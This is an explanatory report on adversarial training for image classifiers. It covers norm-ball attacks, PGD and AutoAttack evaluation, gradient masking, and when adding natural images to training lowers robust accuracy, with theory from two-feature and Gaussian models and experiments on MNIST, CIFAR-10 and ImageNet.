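# Natural images in adversarial training: when they are harmless and when they cost robust accuracy

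## Norm balls, adversarial training and where natural images enter

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The classifier is usually a neural network that gives an image a score for each of several classes. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a wrong class gets the highest score. Ordinary networks are easy to fool this way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised a network's error rate to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using only one computed step per image.

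Adversarial training generates such altered images while the network is learning and trains the network on them. Each one starts from an unaltered image, called a natural example (many authors write "clean example"). The test set also consists of natural examples, but the best-known version of the method never trains the network on them. Experiments on adding them back to training have had very different results. In some there was almost no harm, in others the network gained ordinary accuracy but lost some robustness, and in others it lost nearly all its robustness.

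### The norm ball

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number of levels from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A norm measures how far apart two such lists are. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change in any single number, while the ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm ball of radius ε around an image x contains every valid image within distance ε of it:

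B(x) = { z ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }, where d is the number of values in the image.

The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still treats as the standard budget. (Some papers write the same radius as ε = 8, counting in levels, or round it to 0.031.) If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and may also change every other value in the image by up to 8 levels, because the limit applies to each value separately. A red value of 3 can rise to 11 but can only fall to 0. A value at least 8 levels from both ends of the scale therefore has 17 possible settings, and if all 3,072 values in the image do, the ball contains 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, storable images, including the natural image.

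The ℓ2 norm instead limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels. With ε = 0.5, another common setting, the attacker can change one pixel value by 127 levels, or every value equally by about two.

Changes of eight levels do damage because they add up across many input values. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average absolute weight.

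### Two accuracies and one objective

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Since the ball includes the unperturbed image, robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy.

Each accuracy has a matching training objective, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set the two side by side. Write θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss (a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability) and E for the average over the data. Ordinary training looks for

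min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

while adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The second is the min-max objective from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The inner maximization is an attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization trains the network to reduce that loss. If the loss is small at the worst point of the ball, it is small everywhere in the ball.

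For logistic regression, the simplest classifier that outputs a probability, the inner maximum has an exact solution, namely the sign-of-the-weights perturbation just described. Deep networks have no such formula, and Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each of the 3,072 numbers whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves every number by a fixed step s in the direction that raises the loss. Some numbers may now lie outside the permitted range, so the attack clips each of those back to the nearest permitted value. That clipping is the projection, written Π below. Then it computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats:

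xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + s · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

During training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two levels each. Suppose the pixel with red value 120 starts at random at 117 and its gradient stays positive. The first five steps raise it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth takes it to 128, the edge of the ball, and it stays there for the seventh. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, is the same procedure with a single step of size ε from the natural image.

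The training algorithm then updates θ using the gradient of the loss at the image where the attack stopped. By Danskin's theorem, this gradient gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum loss in the ball if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition quite holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The update uses the natural image only as the centre of the ball.

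### What an attack can establish

Nobody can check 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, so in practice robust accuracy means accuracy under a stated attack. If the attack finds a misclassified image inside the ball, the network is not robust there, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, and the same network scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

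The bound can be very loose when the gradients are useless to the attacker, a condition known as gradient masking, which can arise unintentionally. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant changes no decisions, but it pushes the probabilities to the extremes, and the computed gradient can become exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a PGD-type attack on cross-entropy and 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

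Gradient masking was common in the early literature. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on it, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. They also listed signs of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, random sampling in the ball finds errors that PGD misses, or accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. They saw no sign of masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

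Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn (all of them on CIFAR-10) and maximises a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

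Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another model scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is sometimes close to the true value. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack's upper bound is 93.96%.

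AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the latest from 2024. On average, they reach 87.49% accuracy on natural images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, while the most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. For 41 of the models, Bunzel could find the natural accuracy of the same architecture under ordinary training. The robust versions' natural accuracy is 7.92 percentage points lower on average. A loss of that size is an obvious reason to return natural examples to the training set.

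### Batch normalization

Networks learn from small batches of images, and most image classifiers use batch normalization, which makes the result for each image depend on the rest of its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. It acts on activations, the intermediate values that the network computes before its scores, and it has two parts that later experiments separate.

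The first part of the layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² of each activation a over the current batch, subtracts μ and divides by σ. The second part applies a scale γ and an offset β, so the output is γ(a − μ)/σ + β. (In practice, a tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.) Training adjusts γ and β like the other weights, and they carry over from batch to batch, whereas μ and σ are recomputed for each batch. After training, the layer uses fixed averages of the batch statistics, so the output for a test image no longer depends on the other images in its batch.

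Natural examples can affect adversarial training through the normalization layers as well as through the loss. Suppose an activation takes the values 1 and 3 on two perturbed images. Normalized by themselves, these values become −1 and 1. If the batch also contains two natural images with values 5 and 7, the perturbed images' values become −1.34 and −0.45, although the images themselves have not changed. For this reason, some researchers give the two kinds of image separate normalization layers.

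### Mixing natural images back in

Mixed training combines the two objectives with a weight α on the natural examples:

min over θ of E[ α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

At α = 0 this is adversarial-only training, the min-max method. At α = 1 it is ordinary training.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that adversarial training originally used natural and adversarial examples together. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout because this initial guess worked well enough that they did not try other values. Mądry and colleagues then dropped the natural term. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) restored it to maintain accuracy on natural images, adding the two losses with equal weight, which amounts to α = 0.5.

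The same α can describe different kinds of batches. Goodfellow and colleagues paired each image with its perturbed copy and included both in the loss. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead replaced 16 of the 32 images in a batch with perturbed versions, and gave each adversarial image a weight of 0.3 relative to a natural one. The natural images therefore made up 16/(16 + 0.3 × 16) of the total weight, so α was about 0.77. Without batch normalization, and with randomly drawn batches, pairing and replacement at equal α have the same objective on average. With batch normalization, the objectives can differ because the batch statistics depend on which images pass through the network together.

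Mixed training also needs to be tested with a strong attack, because a weaker one can make the natural images seem to do little harm. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, ε = 8/255 and one shared set of normalization layers. Its accuracy was 49.75% under ten steps of PGD but 7.03% under AutoAttack.

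### Three places for a natural image in a ball

So far the natural image has been the centre of its own ball. Mixed training creates this case by adding the image x, with its own label, to the training set alongside the worst point that the attack finds around x.

A ball B(x) may also contain a different natural image x′ of the same class y. The min-max objective already penalises any label but y throughout B(x), so adding x′ to the data is consistent with it. Adding x′ also introduces a new ball, centred on x′, that extends partly beyond B(x).

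If x′ belongs to a different class, no classifier can be both right about x′ and robust at x, because robustness at x requires the label y at x′. Conflicts can arise even when neither image lies in the other's ball, since two balls overlap whenever their centres are within 2ε of each other. Mądry and colleagues mention an extreme case: an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so all the balls share a point and robust classification is impossible. At ε = 8/255, one CIFAR-10 image lies in another's ball only if all 3,072 values agree to within eight levels, and the two balls don't overlap at all if even one value differs by 17 levels. Few pairs of independent photographs are likely to be that close.

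Most often, then, the added natural image is the centre of the ball. This case also looks the most harmless, because the image is already in the ball and has the right label. But points in a ball are not equally useful as training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random points of the ball by adding noise of up to ε = 0.25 to each pixel of MNIST images. The fast gradient sign attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for training without noise. Mixed training on natural images and worst-case perturbations reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on correctly labelled random points had therefore given the networks almost no protection against the attack. The natural image is not a worst-case point either, and in mixed training it takes a share α of the loss. Does including it change what the network learns about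 the rest of the ball?

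## The containment argument and a two-feature model that tests it

A simple argument suggests that it does not. The attack may choose δ = 0, so the worst loss in a ball is never smaller than the loss at its centre. Write N(θ) for the average loss on natural images and R(θ) for the average worst-case loss. Then

0 ≤ N(θ) ≤ R(θ) for every θ.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write the same relation for error rates as robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right at the centre of the ball but wrong somewhere else in it.

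Suppose some classifier reaches R = 0. Its natural loss is then also 0, and so is the mixed objective αN + (1 − α)R, which cannot go lower. Conversely, for any α below 1 the mixed objective is 0 only if R is 0. The best classifiers are therefore the same whether α is 0, 0.5 or 0.99, and the natural examples are redundant. Only at α = 1 does the set grow, because ordinary training also accepts classifiers that are right at the centre of every ball and wrong elsewhere. (Cross-entropy never quite reaches 0, but it can come arbitrarily close if the classifier is right throughout the balls.)

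The argument fails when no available classifier has zero worst-case loss. Suppose the choice is between one classifier that misclassifies 20% of natural images and 40% under attack, and a second that misclassifies 10% and 45%. Adversarial-only training selects the first. With α = 0.5, the average errors are 30% and 27.5%, so mixed training selects the second, and adding natural images lowers robust accuracy by five points.

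There is still a limit to the damage. If θ* minimises the mixed objective, its mixed loss is no higher than that of any other classifier θ′, and rearranging gives

R(θ*) ≤ R(θ′) + α/(1 − α) · [N(θ′) − N(θ*)].

At α = 0.5, the worst-case loss can rise by no more than the natural loss falls. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, used here as θ′, has a natural error of 12.7% and an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. If 44.04% is its true robust accuracy, a classifier that exactly minimised the equal mix of the two error rates would have a robust accuracy of at least 31%. The mixed-trained network of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, also at α = 0.5, had only 7.03%. Assuming its architecture could have matched the older network, the trade-off between the two error rates cannot explain a loss that large. Real training differs from the ideal because it minimises cross-entropy instead of the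 number of errors, uses a finite set of images, and relies on an attack that can miss the worst point of the ball.

A worst-case loss above zero does not always create a conflict either. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions around opposite means. Suppose the classes are equally common, with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can move an input by 0.5. A threshold at 0 misclassifies 15.9% of natural inputs and 30.9% under attack. No classifier can achieve a lower error rate in either case, so natural examples do not change the best threshold at any α. A conflict can arise only when the best natural classifier differs from the best robust classifier.

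### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which they are very different. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p (at least 0.5) and −y otherwise;
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the strong feature x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for natural accuracy will therefore use the weak features.

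Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label shifts the expected value of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and it still matches the label 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. If ε is at least 2η, a classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

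pδ/(1 − p),

where δ is now an error rate and not a perturbation.

The proof uses only the attack just described. It makes the weak features of an input labelled +1 follow exactly the distribution that they have for the label −1, and vice versa, so the classifier cannot tell from them whether an attack has taken place. Two numbers then describe any classifier, however complicated. Let u be the probability that it contradicts both kinds of feature when they point to the same label, and v the probability that it sides with the strong feature when they disagree (each averaged over the two labels). On natural inputs the weak features point to the true label. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, so

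natural error = pu + (1 − p)v.

Under the attack the weak features point to the wrong label. The classifier is right if it sides with a correct strong feature, or if it contradicts both when both are wrong:

accuracy under attack = pv + (1 − p)u.

The coefficient of v is p/(1 − p) times as large in the second line as in the first. For u the ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is no larger than p/(1 − p) because p is at least 0.5. Accuracy under this attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the natural error. Allowing other perturbations in the ball can only lower accuracy.

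With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% natural accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is at most 76% for a classifier with 96% natural accuracy, at most 19% for one with 99%, and zero for one with 100%.

Training reaches these extremes, at least for linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a margin between the classes, for η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% natural accuracy and less than 1% accuracy under attack. Adversarial-only training gives zero weight to every weak feature, so both accuracies equal p.

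### Mixed training in the two-feature model

Tsipras and colleagues did not work out the mixed objective for this distribution, so the calculation below is this report's own, building on their theorem and proof. It uses 0-1 loss and assumes that 2η ≤ ε < 1 and that d is large enough for the averages of the two classes to have negligible overlap.

Start with a true worst-case attack. The strong feature alone has an error rate of 1 − p on natural and attacked inputs alike, so its mixed loss is 1 − p for every α. The weak average makes no natural errors and is always wrong under attack, so its mixed loss is 1 − α. Could a compromise between them do better? By the theorem, a classifier with natural error N has a robust error of at least 1 − pN/(1 − p). Its mixed loss is then at least

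αN + (1 − α)[1 − pN/(1 − p)].

This expression is linear in N, so between N = 0 and N = 1 − p it is lowest at one of the endpoints, which are the two classifiers already considered. If N is above 1 − p, robust error is also above 1 − p, and the strong feature alone does better. The lowest possible mixed loss is therefore the smaller of 1 − p and 1 − α, and the strong feature alone gives the lower loss as long as α is below p.

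With p = 0.95 and α = 0.5, the strong feature has a mixed loss of 5% and the weak average has 50%. Natural examples can therefore make up half the loss without changing the best classifier, even though accuracy and robustness conflict directly in this distribution. At α = 0.96, the weak average has the lower loss (4% against 5%), and robust accuracy drops from 95% to zero. If the strong feature is less reliable, the switch happens at a lower α. The weight of about 0.77 that Kurakin and colleagues gave natural images would be harmless at p = 0.95 but would destroy robustness at p = 0.7.

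The result changes if the attack is a fixed one that always shifts the weak features by 2η against the label, whatever the classifier does. Combining the two equations from the proof gives a mixed loss of

(1 − α) + u[α − (1 − p)] + v[α − p].

The best u is 1 if α is below 1 − p and 0 if α is above it. The best v is 1 if α is below p and 0 if α is above it. For p = 0.95 there are three outcomes:

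| Weight α on natural examples | Best classifier | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under the fixed shift | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | weak average, read backwards | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| above 0.95 | weak average | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In adversarial-only training (α = 0) against this attack, the classifier learns that the weak features always indicate the wrong class, so it predicts the opposite one. It classifies every attacked input correctly and every natural input incorrectly. A worst-case attack would expose this failure by leaving the input unchanged, which the fixed attack never does. Natural examples prevent the failure once their weight exceeds 5%, so they can be what makes the classifier robust when the attack is imperfect. PGD is much less rigid because it recomputes its direction for the current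 network, but Kurakin and colleagues found a related failure with one-step attacks, which they called label leaking.

However, adding natural examples does not fix every imperfect attack. Let ε be at least 4η, and let the fixed attack shift the weak features by 4η. For the label +1, the weak average is then near η on natural inputs and near −3η on attacked ones. For the label −1, it is near −η and 3η. These four values are distinct, so a classifier can fit all of them and reach zero mixed loss at any α. Its true robust accuracy is still zero, because a shift of 2η moves an input from η to −η, where the classifier predicts the other label. The containment argument requires the true maximum of the loss over the ball, and a low loss at the natural image and one other point is weak evidence of a low loss between them.

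### From a jump to a gradual exchange

The switch at α = p is abrupt because the trade-off between natural and robust error in this model is linear. On a plot of the two errors, the frontier, where neither error can fall without the other rising, is a straight line from the weak average to the strong feature. Moving toward the strong feature lowers robust error by p/(1 − p) points for each point of natural error added. This move improves the mixed objective only if p/(1 − p) exceeds α/(1 − α), the ratio of the weights on natural and robust error. Because both ratios are constant along the line, the optimum is at the strong feature when α < p and at the weak average when α > p.

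If features varied in strength, the rate would differ along the frontier. Suppose a third classifier lies between the two extremes, and the three have natural and robust accuracies of 100% and 0%, 97% and 60%, and 80% and 80% (invented figures). As α falls from 1, the best choice switches from the first classifier to the second at about 0.95 and from the second to the third at about 0.54, so two smaller jumps replace one large one. With many features of different strengths, the jumps can become small enough to look like a curve.

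A smooth loss can remove the steps altogether. If both losses are convex in the weights and their weighted sum has a single minimum, a small change in α moves that minimum only slightly. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out such a case exactly. Here the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true value is a weighted sum of normally distributed features plus noise, the loss is the squared error, and the attacker is limited in the ℓ2 norm. For a weight vector θ the worst-case loss is

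(|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)²,

where ⟨x, θ⟩ is the prediction. Shorter vectors give the attacker less to work with, while the true vector θ₀ gives the best natural predictions.

Javanmard and colleagues trace the whole frontier by minimising weighted sums of the natural and the adversarial risk (the expected losses), which is mixed training with unlimited data. The solution is always θ₀ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the weights. Solving their equations for one of their examples, with ε = 0.5 and with the noise variance and the average squared coefficient of θ₀ both equal to 1 after scaling, gives these values:

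| Weight α on natural risk | Factor applied to θ₀ | Natural risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

Both risks change gradually as the proportion of natural examples changes. An equal mix of natural and adversarial examples removes most of the excess natural risk and raises adversarial risk only slightly. The last small reductions in natural risk raise adversarial risk disproportionately.

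Javanmard and colleagues also show that, with enough data, adversarial-only training can reach every point on this frontier by varying the training radius. In the example, an equal mix at ε = 0.5 gives the same solution as adversarial-only training at an ε of about 0.29. Adding natural examples here is equivalent to training against a weaker attacker. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) has a similar result for general norms. Under its approximation to the adversarial risk, putting a weight of α on the natural risk has the same effect as multiplying the squared radius by 1 − α.

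Classification can behave in the same way. If one class in the Gaussian model of Dobriban and colleagues makes up 20% of the data instead of half, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold with the lowest natural error is 0.69. It gives 11.2% natural error and 20.8% robust error. The threshold with the lowest robust error is 1.39, farther into the rarer class's side, and gives 13.7% natural error and 18.6% robust error. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 traces a smooth tradeoff curve between the two errors, even though the loss only counts errors.

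For ℓ∞ attacks on two Gaussian classes, Dobriban and colleagues find that the best robust linear classifier weights each feature by its mean, shrunk toward zero by ε, and drops any feature whose mean is smaller than ε in magnitude. With ε = 0.1, features with means 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 get weights in the ratio 0.4 to 0.1 to 0. As ε grows, more features drop out, starting with the weakest.

Tsipras and colleagues saw this pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens, with ε = 0.2. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, and reached 98.38% natural accuracy and 13.69% accuracy under attack on the training images. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, and reached 94.05% natural accuracy and 76.05% under attack. They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels.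 Beyond a certain point, including more weakly correlated pixels raised natural accuracy and lowered robustness.

These are reasons to expect a gradual trade-off in image classifiers, and Tsipras and colleagues mostly found one when they trained on half-and-half batches. They are not a proof, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, and even simple models can change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues studied three Gaussian classes in a row, using classifiers that divide the line into three intervals. They found that a slight change in the class proportions can make the best robust classifier stop predicting the middle class. The interval for that class must be more than 2ε wide to help against the attack, and a narrower one gives lower robust accuracy than having no interval for that class.

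### Humans are accurate and robust

People recognise photographs well, and changes of a few brightness levels do not fool them. Nakkiran (2019) takes this as a reason to reject the idea that image classification forces a choice between accuracy and robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, he suggests that today's classifiers may instead be too simple.

One of his examples resembles the two-feature model without its strong feature. Each of n features is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. Adding up the features gives a very accurate classifier when n is large. But the expected sum is only 0.02n in the direction of the label, and an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 0.5n. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to such an attacker. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes the attack,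 so its robust accuracy equals its natural accuracy. The containment argument therefore applies to mixed training when rounding is available, because the worst-case error is then close to zero, but it fails on the same data when only linear classifiers are allowed.

Rounding does not help in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because an attack can make the weak features of one class indistinguishable from the natural weak features of the other. Their theorem covers every classifier, although Morris, Murray and Stinson describe it as a result about linear ones in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026). More data would not help either, since the theorem assumes full knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) likewise proves, for a simplified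 kind of transformer, that adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

Tsipras and colleagues give two replies to the human objection. The first is that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. If so, humans don't show that a classifier can have both the highest natural accuracy and full robustness. The second reply is that such a classifier may exist but be beyond current models. Their accuracy could depend on non-robust features, in which case robust training would lower it by removing those features.

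The second reply is a substantial concession because it places the conflict in the models and not necessarily in the images, which is close to Nakkiran's position. Morris and colleagues give some theoretical support for the idea that sufficiently flexible classifiers would suffer less. They compare the best robust classifier for two classes with the best natural one and show that their boundaries differ by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the natural boundary is smooth enough. The two classifiers therefore converge as ε shrinks.

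This result does not contradict the two-feature model, whose strong feature takes only two values and so violates the assumption of continuous densities. The result also guarantees little for images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that number times ε is about 96, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the bound allows the boundary to lie anywhere.

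In mixed training, the natural examples are sure to be redundant only if the network being trained can itself bring the worst-case loss close to zero, so it does not matter much whether an ideal classifier exists. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack.

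## The first measurements: mixed batches on ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the earliest experiments on adversarial training, researchers kept the natural images by default because they mainly wanted fewer errors on ordinary test images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that a mixture of natural and adversarial images regularized a network somewhat, reducing its tendency to learn accidents of the training set (overfitting). But their method of finding adversarial images was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues solved this problem with the fast gradient sign method, and also presented their equal mix of natural and adversarial losses as a regularizer.

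### Fewer errors on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested a network with 240 units per layer that already used dropout, a regularizer that switches off random units during training. Mixed training lowered its natural error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%, or 10 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images. When they enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer, it overfitted slightly with ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%. Mixed training lowered this to an average of 0.782% over five runs.

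They also changed the stopping rule for the mixed runs. The error on natural validation images had levelled off while the adversarial error was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide how long to train. Some of the improvement may be due to that choice.

These figures compare mixed training with ordinary training. They show that adversarial images can improve natural accuracy, although later researchers found the opposite on larger problems. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a network trained only on adversarial images, so their results cannot show whether the natural half of the loss made the network more or less robust.

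### Varying the mix on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on batches of 32 images and varied k, the number they replaced with adversarial versions. Each adversarial image counted 0.3 times as much as a natural one, so the weight on natural images was α = (32 − k)/(32 − k + 0.3k). When k = 32, α is 0 and the model trains only on adversarial images.

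They made the adversarial images by taking one gradient step towards the class the network gave the lowest probability. They tested with the same attack on 50,000 images that the network had not seen in training. In the table, ε is in brightness levels.

| Adversarial images per batch (k) | Weight α on natural images | Natural accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
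|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.77 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 0.53 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 0 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Natural images seemed to reduce robust accuracy little, if at all. With 16 natural images in the batch instead of none, natural accuracy was 1.3 points higher, while accuracy at ε = 16 was only 0.4 points lower. For a test set of this size, the 95% margin of error on a single figure near 75% is also about 0.4 points, so the loss could be due to chance. At ε = 2 and ε = 8, accuracy was slightly higher with the half-natural batches. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that using more than 16 adversarial images did not significantly improve robustness, and they used k = 16 for most of their other experiments.

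The batches probably differed less than k suggests. Kurakin and colleagues recommend drawing a new ε for each training image from a normal distribution centred on zero and truncated to the range 0 to 16 levels. Small values are then the most likely, and about one image in ten is perturbed by less than one level. If they did this here, a batch with k = 32 still contained about three nearly natural images.

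### A weak attack and masked gradients

The table itself shows that the attack was weak. Robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. Yet at k = 16 the measured accuracy rises from 73.8% at ε = 2 to 76.1% at ε = 8. So for at least 2.3% of the images, the attack at ε = 8 failed to find a misclassified point that lay within two levels of the natural image.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested an iterative version of the attack. At ε = 16, 20 steps of one level each reduced the accuracy of their adversarially trained network to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. At ε = 2, the figures were 29.1% and 23.3%. The adversarially trained network had so little robustness at ε = 16 that natural images could hardly have reduced it. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative attacks instead, they gained no robustness and could not avoid a significant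 loss of natural accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the network of Kurakin and colleagues had learned to mask its gradients. At ε = 16/256, its accuracy was 73.4% under the single-step attack. Accuracy fell to 35.2% when the attacker used half the budget for a step in a random direction before following the gradient. The random step moved the image out of a small, sharply curved region where the gradient was misleading. A two-step attack that followed the gradient both times left accuracy at 41.7%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the gradient. Perturbations computed on a different, ordinary network also did more damage than the single-step attack on the network itself, which is one of the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

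A network can reach a low loss on single-step attacks in two ways. Either the ball around the natural image contains no point with a high loss, or the loss curves so sharply near the image that one gradient step ends at a harmless point. In the second case, the network only has to classify the natural image and that harmless point correctly. Similarly, a classifier in the two-feature model can fit both the natural inputs and inputs shifted by a fixed 4η, at any α, and still have no robustness. If Inception v3 did something similar, fitting natural images did not make it harder to fit adversarial ones, or the reverse, which would explain why accuracy under attack barely changed between k = 16 and k = 32.

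### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely class as the target because training on images from the usual fast gradient sign method had made a network more accurate on attacked images than on natural ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on natural images and 88.7% on images attacked at ε = 8.

They call the effect label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The perturbation therefore carries information about the label, and the network can learn to recognise the perturbation. They say an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not.

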